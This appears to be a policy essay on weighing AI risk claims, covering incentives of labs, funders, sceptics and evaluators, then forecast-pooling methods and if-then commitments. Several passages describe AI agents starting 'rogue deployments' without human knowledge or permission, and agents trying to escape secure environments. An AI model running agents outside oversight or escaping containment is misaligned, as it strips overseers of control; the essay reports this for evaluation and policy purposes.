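Three months after the August report, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering raised about $81 billion and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after a day of trading. A company preparing such a sale has an obvious reason not to announce that it has passed a warning threshold, because investors might then expect delays and new regulation. Nothing shows that the sale influenced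 the wording in August, but readers should still give much less weight to a company's reassurances in this position and more to its admissions of danger.

That extra weight should depend on how much the admission could hurt the organization. Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose important risks, and investors can sue over omissions. Lawyers therefore list many dangers that managers consider remote, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence. Actions can be stronger evidence. Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors could have punished the company for this, so the delay deserves some weight. Yet the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and smaller-scale research continued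 throughout.

Employees have their own incentives. Carlsmith, who developed his six-step argument while at Open Philanthropy, described them when he left for Anthropic. He worried that he might come to rely on the salary, that owning shares might make him reluctant to push for anything that hurt the company, and that he would spend his days among colleagues with similar opinions. He may write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, but he needs approval to write about his work at the company. He planned to tell its communications staff informally about other pieces.

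Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. If his risk estimate falls sharply, they will have to judge whether he learned something there or absorbed the company's outlook. He refused to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', since he might have good reasons to change them.

### Nonprofits and their donors

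A safety nonprofit needs donors who think the danger is serious. If MIRI concluded that superintelligence was easy to control, it would have trouble explaining why anyone should fund it. Its warnings are therefore weaker evidence than the same warnings from a group whose funding didn't depend on them, but a reassuring statement from MIRI would be very strong evidence.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes a different criticism through satire. It imagines a country that ignores ordinary drone accidents and pays new graduates and drone bloggers large sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The funder hires people who already share its belief that this is likely, so nobody changes their mind for money.

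Selection of this kind can make a field look more united than it is. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, half of them very worried about AI and half not. A funder supports 60 percent of the worried applicants and 20 percent of the others. It then has 30 worried grantees and 10 others, so 75 percent of its grantees are worried, compared with 50 percent of applicants. An outsider who counts opinions among the grantees will mistake the funder's preference for expert agreement. The worried researchers may still be right, since believing in a risk before studying it doesn't make the belief false.

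Karpf thinks almost the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist community, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. That may explain much of the agreement among safety nonprofits, but it explains less about the 1,580 researchers in Alexander's survey, most of whom worked at universities.

Selection has a stronger effect when one foundation supplies most of a field's funding, because a researcher it turns down has few other places to go. Grantees may also adjust their opinions to keep its support. People with direct experience disagree about whether grantees did this at Open Philanthropy. The researcher who said the foundation's staff had hidden their beliefs from grantees was frustrated by the secrecy, and argued to the staff that the lab was too opinionated to copy anyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the researcher admits that some grantees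 may have conformed anyway, but thinks people deferred to the foundation more for its reputation as a group of good thinkers than for its money, much as others defer to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky believes that grantees knew which views would get funded, and that the foundation also selected people who already held them. He didn't estimate how much each mattered. One difficulty for his account is that a grantee trying to please the foundation might not have known which view to adopt. Another participant thought that most people working on the foundation's AI risk grants gave higher estimates of the danger than Carlsmith did. That participant had also found Carlsmith's paper "silly".

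Concern about reputation may also have affected funding. A commenter in the discussion recalled a grant report in which the foundation said it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. If the rumour was true, applicants had a reason to avoid sounding eccentric, whatever they believed about the risk.

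Both main witnesses have a stake in the answer, since one worked at a lab that took the foundation's money and the other leads an institute that wanted more of it. A foundation could get better evidence by recording applicants' risk estimates before it decides on their grants and asking again three years later. If only the successful applicants had moved towards the foundation's view, that would suggest drift, whereas a difference between the two groups that existed from the start and had not changed would suggest selection.

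Some donors also have interests that don't favour alarm. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic could argue from this that the foundation's grantees have a reason to criticise Anthropic less, while another accuses the same grantees of exaggerating the danger.

### Sceptics and opponents of regulation

People who play down the danger have interests too. LeCun, the only 2018 Turing Award winner who isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. The three founders of Mechanize, who called the case for doom unfalsifiable, would lose their business if governments accepted that case. Marcus has no comparable company to protect, but he has built a public reputation on doubting the industry's claims, and admitting a large mistake would damage it.

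Organized opposition to regulation is better funded. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The most active accounts included ones linked to the White House, to industry-affiliated advocacy groups such as Leading the Future, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that advocacy.

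Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so he can show that industry figures were prominent among them but not what share of all criticism came from industry. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype. He concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread the opposite message, which also deserves scepticism.

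A legislator should apply the same arithmetic to claims that the danger is exaggerated. Suppose an investor in AI companies would make this claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were not. The investor's statement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of the sceptical view, as weak as a warning from a group whose income depends on alarm. Concessions again count for more. When Marcus wrote after the Hugging Face attack that people were not wrong to be concerned, he conceded something to people he had criticized for years, so the remark deserves more weight than another of his dismissals.

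The source of an argument matters less once someone can check the argument. If an industry lobbyist says that a bill would require a test that doesn't exist, a legislator can find out whether the test exists and doesn't need to discount the claim because of who pays the lobbyist.

### Resignations and lost equity

Some employees have risked or given up large sums when leaving AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic two months before it went public. Alexander says there are dozens of others.

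Such sacrifices are good evidence that a person is sincere, but weaker evidence that the person is right. Someone who only wanted money would have stayed, and Kokotajlo could have left quietly. But Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, and giving up $2 million to say so doesn't make that estimate better calibrated. Money may also matter less to someone who expects the world to end soon. And leaving can bring attention, as when Coxon's announcement received 173 million views.

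A single resignation is weak evidence of danger if many people could have resigned. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers, and each has a 3 percent chance of resigning in alarm in a given year if the danger is serious and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. At least one resignation is then 99.8 percent likely if the danger is serious and 87 percent likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. Exactly six resignations would give a ratio of about 14 if the researchers decided independently, but they often don't, because one departure can encourage another. A legislator therefore needs to know how many people left, how many could have left, and whether those who left were friends or teammates.

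The weight of a claim also depends on what the person making it knew. Coxon had worked on training models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, so he had seen things that outsiders had not. Amodei could have dismissed a departing employee as misinformed, but he answered that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. This suggests that Coxon's account of the company's progress was not far off. But for the chance of extinction, Coxon cited an estimate of more than 10 percent that other researchers had already made public. Hinton called such a figure not unreasonable, though he said that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible one.

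If former employees have signed an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused, promising not to criticize the company, their silence offers almost no reassurance. A legislator can ask former staff whether they are free to speak before drawing any conclusion from their silence.

In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He too has an interest here, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory that could hire some of those who leave. More departures would let the public hear from more people with inside knowledge who no longer depend on a company's approval. They would also make the opinions of those who stay less informative. If most of the worried researchers leave, a later survey may find the remaining staff relaxed mainly because their worried colleagues are gone.

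Carlsmith considered the question before joining Anthropic and reached a different conclusion from Bengio's. He thought that AI companies are unusually well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation, and that people inside can help them do so. This holds only if the company allows the evidence to be shared.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by seeing a company's evidence without having a stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

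METR meets the financial part of this standard better than many auditors. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute and foundations, individuals and funds that support AI safety work. It also earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. These ties give some support both to critics who suspect that its donors want alarming findings and to those who suspect that the companies want reassuring ones.

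METR's operational independence is more doubtful. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR staff acknowledged in the report that they rely on good relations with the companies and that this affected their choices. They set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor especially relevant, and they tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

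The pilot also let any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information, much as a drug company can leave a bad trial unpublished. Readers can't tell whether any company withdrew besides the four named. METR still reported an unwelcome finding, that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

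The terms improved later in the year. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

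| Arrangement | Who may publish | What the company may remove | Other control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | METR, without their approval | Any private information about itself | Could withdraw silently |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no company veto | Information in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Can end the access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor, within an agreed scope | Confidential information | Can request a delay |

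A veto would be worse than any of these powers, because a company could use it to hide a whole conclusion. But redaction can remove most of what a reader needs. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

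The House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the missing material in November. White refused, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Her reason is plausible, but evidence that a company has found a way to improve AI faster is both the most alarming kind and the kind most useful to competitors, so a company can justify removing more when the truth is more worrying.

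Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't serve as one at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Some safety groups make a related complaint about each other, that people stay quiet to protect their access.

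These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but weaker reasons to disbelieve what METR reports. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator anxious to please would have avoided. It also agreed that the July models posed a low risk, although some of its donors might have preferred a more alarming answer. Because METR's interests could bias it either way, a legislator can't assume that its errors all go in the same direction.

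Even with more access, a second opinion would still be needed. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, has said that evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic could let an evaluator with different donors and no social ties to its staff examine the evidence it withheld from the committee, without showing it to competitors. Agreement between that evaluator and METR would mean more than METR's word alone.

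## How can rival estimates be combined when no outcome is known?

A legislator who has discounted each organization's claims to account for its interests is still left with very different estimates. Pooling combines these into one probability using a fixed rule. On AI risk, the common rules give such different results that the choice of rule can affect the answer more than any evidence does. Other methods give more weight to people who do well on test questions, or pay people for honest answers, but none can show that a whole group is wrong about extinction.

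### Three pooling rules

Suppose three organizations put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.4, 5 and 90 percent. The arithmetic mean is:

(0.4 + 5 + 90) / 3 = 31.8%

The median is the middle estimate, 5 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, the legislator converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

∛(0.00402 × 0.0526 × 9) ≈ 0.124

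Odds of 0.124 to 1 are a probability of 11.0 percent. Moving someone from the median of 5 percent to the mean of 31.8 percent would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9. The evaluator's report that moved the legislator from 10 to 31 percent had a likelihood ratio less than half as large.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the three organizations is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for this reason and because it keeps related estimates consistent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5 percent, so the three add up to only about 97 percent. A commenter suggested scaling them up to total 100 percent, but the author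 replied that the estimate for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

The geometric mean of odds gives very low and very high estimates more influence, as if they reflected strong evidence. It also gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose all three organizations accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The geometric mean of odds rises to 33 percent in either order. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 39 percent if each organization updates first and 65 percent if the legislator pools first. The 65 percent is correct if exactly one organization is right, because the evidence should also raise confidence in the organization that most expected it.

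The median is the middle estimate, so it is not affected by how far the other estimates are from it. It works well if most people are roughly right and a few are wildly wrong, but a median of 5 percent would stay the same even if the highest estimate fell from 90 percent to 6 percent.

An organization that knows the rule can exploit it by exaggerating. The table shows what happens if the least worried organization reports one in a billion, or the most worried reports 99.9999 percent.

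| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest becomes one in a billion | Highest becomes 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 31.8% | 31.7% | 35.1% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.0% | 0.08% | 86% |

One dishonest report can push the geometric mean of odds almost anywhere. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to extremely low reports, but one group claiming that doom is certain keeps the average of three estimates above 33 percent, whatever the other two report. Exaggeration doesn't move the median here, but recruiting two more groups that report 90 percent would raise it from 5 to 90 percent.

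The legislator can't tell from the numbers alone whether an outlier is a crank or the only person who has checked. In one commenter's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is then about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter imagined the same ten numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guessed from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The legislator has to go back to the arguments to tell which case the 90 percent estimate of AI risk resembles.

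Some participants in that discussion preferred to choose between the rules by testing them. One reported that the median and the geometric mean of odds (equivalently, the average of log odds) had far outperformed the arithmetic mean in the cases he cared about. Another simulated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. The geometric mean of odds did better because the experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme estimates. These results are good reasons to use the geometric mean for benchmark forecasts, but nobody can run such a test on estimates of extinction.

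Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the individual estimates. Suppose two experts start at 50 percent on a claim, each finds separate evidence against it, and both end at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it, and the probability should be 10 percent. All three rules would give 25 percent. If the experts had instead started at 10 percent and risen to 25 percent, the combined estimate should be 50 percent. The legislator therefore needs to know where the experts started and how much their evidence overlaps, because AI experts often share much of their evidence.

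The estimates must also concern the same event. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity depends on whether we assume people would try to deflect it. Similarly, someone who puts AI risk at 5 percent because they expect governments to respond may agree completely with someone who puts it at 40 percent if governments don't, and averaging the two numbers would hide that agreement.

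### Cooke's classical model

The rules above count everyone equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It has informed work on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat.

Calleo (2026) describes the procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organizer knows the answers but they don't. For each quantity, they usually give three values: one they think has a 5 percent chance of being too high, one with a 50 percent chance, and one with a 95 percent chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should fall in each, in order.

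The organizer then measures how far the results depart from those shares:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of answers that fell in band k, and pₖ is the share that should have fallen there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten questions. One true answer falls in Alice's lowest band, four in each of the two middle bands, and one in the highest, so T is 0.89 and her score is about 0.83. For Ben, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. His ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but missed six, so T is 15 and his score is about 0.002.

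Experts also get a score for informativeness, which is higher when their ranges are narrow. An expert who gives a range of zero to a trillion will seldom be wrong but isn't much help. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The organizer sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the test questions. Alice would get more than 99 percent of the weight even without a cutoff, and even if Ben's answers were twice as informative as hers.

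Finally, the organizer takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions for the questions that matter. Averaging the ends of their ranges would be a mistake. Suppose one forecaster is 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another is 90 percent sure that it will arrive between 2047 and 2051. Averaging the distributions keeps both periods as possibilities, while averaging the ends gives 2037 to 2041, which both forecasters think unlikely.

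### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, expanded the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

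Performance-based weights did better overall because they produced narrower ranges. On new questions they were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they were more informative. In the 33 earlier studies they were about twice as informative, which is roughly equivalent to making a 90 percent range half as wide. A policymaker who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

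Cooke is testing his own method here, and some other researchers got weaker results. In an early test by Robert Clemen, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later test on 40 studies found no significant difference. Both tests removed one question at a time and used the others to set the weights. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80 percent chance, another gives it 20 percent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if a tester removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing a head likewise gives the missing head only a 32 percent chance. The objection is fair, but it doesn't replace an independent test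 that avoids the problem.

Experts are worth testing because fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. But most of those studies used about ten questions, and a short test can misjudge an expert. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who say that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

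Calleo adds that the answers to test questions often share a cause. If one unexpected event moves many answers in the same direction, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of them. In his simulations, a test meant to reject 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

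### What would the test questions be?

Test questions about AI benchmarks, company revenue and computing costs would be easy to write, but the unexpectedly fast progress since 2022 affected nearly all of these, so the problem Calleo describes would be severe. Performance weighting would mainly favor people who had expected fast progress, whatever their reasons. In the XPT, people's short-run accuracy hardly correlated with their estimates of long-run risk.

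Better questions would be about the later steps towards a catastrophe. An organizer might ask how often agents in a secure environment will try to escape next year, what share of falsified records an automated monitor will catch, or how many days a company will take to disclose a serious incident. If people predict these well, their estimates of whether companies and governments can contain small failures would deserve more weight.

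No test question covers Carlsmith's fifth step, in which the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. An organizer could use performance weights for his earlier steps and equal weights for that one. A single weighted average for the whole argument would weight people's opinions about human extinction by their skill at predicting benchmarks.

### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

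Other methods replace the missing outcome with other people's answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people what they think and how they expect everyone else to answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose an organizer asks a company's safety researchers whether the risk of extinction is above 10 percent. Thirty percent say yes, though everyone had predicted 20 percent. The scores are:

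Yes: ln(30/20) ≈ +0.41

No: ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13

The worried minority scores higher, so the method doesn't just reward agreement with the majority. It encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried researcher usually expects more colleagues to be worried than the rest of the group does, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

This method could help a regulator who suspects that employees or grantees hide their opinions. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that respondents could coordinate on dishonest answers that pay at least as well. The method also assumes that everyone began with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have learned since, which is implausible for AI risk because people seem to start with different ideas of how fragile the world is. Even if the method works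 perfectly, it reveals only what people believe.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters with good records form two separate groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reasoned in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if everyone expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict that group's median is to work hard at finding the truth too.

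They tested this in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly offered some participants prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. In the results below, lower scores mean smaller errors.

| Group | Median score |
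|---|---|
| Lottery prizes | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked almost as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full ranges. However, the superforecasters in the study were competing to predict real outcomes. For extinction, the people being matched would have no such outcome to aim at.

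In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no change in policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Comparing policies this way addresses a complaint by Sarma and colleagues that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

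Nobody can check that number, but the forecasts of deaths without new policies can be compared roughly with what happened. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. Skilled people in two separate teams had agreed closely about which policies were best, yet their combined forecast for all of 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and there had already been almost 317,000 by the end of September.

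Forecasters can also agree without careful analysis. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must predict deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer if the others keep theirs. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful modelling, only the 500 million answer is stable. But they must also believe that careful work will lead everyone to the same answer, and forecasters in the XPT still disagreed after months of argument.

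A forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong has a reason to hide it. In Karger and colleagues' model, people report a weighted average of their own best estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose someone believes that the risk is 10 percent, expects the others to say 1 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth:

(1 × 10% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 3.25%

After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15 percent.

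*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposed using the method for long-range risks, and the XPT did so. The method can encourage people to think hard about a question that will never resolve. But if all the forecasters share a mistaken assumption, they will predict each other's estimates accurately and win prizes anyway. Pooling their estimates would not correct the shared mistake either.

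### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for AI extinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will progress and how governments will respond.

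They also doubt that track records could reveal who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about 100 million forecasts, or a trillion under another common scoring rule, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score higher. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, though nobody has that many resolved questions.

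Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If governments must use an estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' estimates to those of the AI experts, because forecasting specialists have done better in past research. But the experts were more accurate on the AI questions from the XPT that have since resolved.

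Their strongest point is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 5 percent" isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, or to companies and individuals using risk estimates for their own decisions.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on probabilities, because its decisions imply them. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above:

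$10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%

A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an implicit judgement about the risk when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

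Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the judgement either. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments prepare for a wide range of AI crises without estimating how likely each one is. But they note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the government needed. Counting every scenario equally gave terrorism 80 percent of the weight. To limit this skew, they choose scenarios that cover every combination of a few features, such as whether the harm is intended.

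The reply shows that governments must bet, but it doesn't make published estimates more reliable or answer the objection about legitimacy. It does suggest a more modest use for pooled estimates, checking whether they fall above or below the level at which a decision would change. The three pooling rules gave 5, 11.0 and 31.8 percent, all above the 1 percent threshold for the $10 billion safety rule, so the choice of pooling rule doesn't affect that decision. If the same protection cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 10 percent, and a legislator who used the median would reject it while one who used either mean would accept it.

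## What can policymakers and funders do without settling who is right?

To decide on a safety measure, a legislator often only needs to know whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify the measure's cost, not exactly how likely it is. When some rival estimates are high enough and others are not, governments can make action depend on later evidence, and funders can spread their money over several views. Both can also pay for information that will make the next decision easier.

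### When the disagreement matters

The threshold for the $10 billion safety rule came from a general formula. A measure that costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L is worth its cost if the risk is above:

c / (r × L)

The table assumes a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and a measure that removes 1 percent of the risk. It uses the same three estimates as the pooling example: 0.4, 5 and 90 percent.

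| Cost of the measure | Risk needed to justify it | Who should accept it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Everyone |
| $10 billion | 1% | Those who say 5% or 90% |
| $100 billion | 10% | Only those who say 90% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | Nobody |

Although the highest estimate is 225 times the lowest, all three organizations should agree about the cheapest and the most expensive of the four measures. They have reason to disagree only about the other two.

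The same figures give the value of finding out who is right. Suppose a legislator thinks each estimate is equally likely to be correct. The average is 31.8 percent, so the legislator would buy the $100 billion measure. If the true risk is 0.4 percent, the measure brings an expected benefit of only $4 billion and wastes $96 billion. If the risk is 5 percent, it wastes $50 billion. Learning the answer first would save, on average:

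(96 + 50 + 0) / 3 ≈ $49 billion

For the $1 billion measure, the answer would be worth nothing, because none of the three estimates would change the decision.

People also disagree about r, often as much as about the risk. If the $1 billion measure removed only 0.01 percent of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent may therefore oppose a cheap audit because they expect it to achieve nothing. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, who moved to Anthropic in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he doesn't believe humanity must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster, so he looks for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain".

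The cost is hard to estimate too. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They also point out that the argument from catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending. One way to guard against this is to ask for evidence about r. If a legislature passed 200 measures and each was credited with removing 1 percent of the original risk, the claimed reductions would add up to 200 percent, which is impossible.

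Some spending is useful under almost any forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and places where countries can coordinate. They suggest tying other policies to the evidence most relevant to each. Security rules should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, while help for displaced workers can respond to job losses. But governments have to build retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years before those losses appear.

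### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose AI model gains a certain ability must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who expect the ability soon can support the commitment because they think it will bring protections soon, while those who expect it much later, or never, can support it because they think it will require little more than some testing.

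His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model that could give a malicious novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model reached this level could offer it only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting that help. The developer would also have to protect the weights well enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal them.

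It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the trigger. The most direct test, asking novices to build a weapon with the model's help, is far too dangerous. Researchers can instead have them practise similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests only require the model to answer questions, which is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. A model that fails them is therefore probably a poor adviser to a terrorist, but passing is much weaker evidence that it would be a good one.

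Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company introduced stricter protections anyway, in May 2025.

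The commitment changed what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes the company would have made its models less resistant to misuse without it, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is judging a policy he helped create, but he also admits he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. The policy was much less successful at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and rival companies to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

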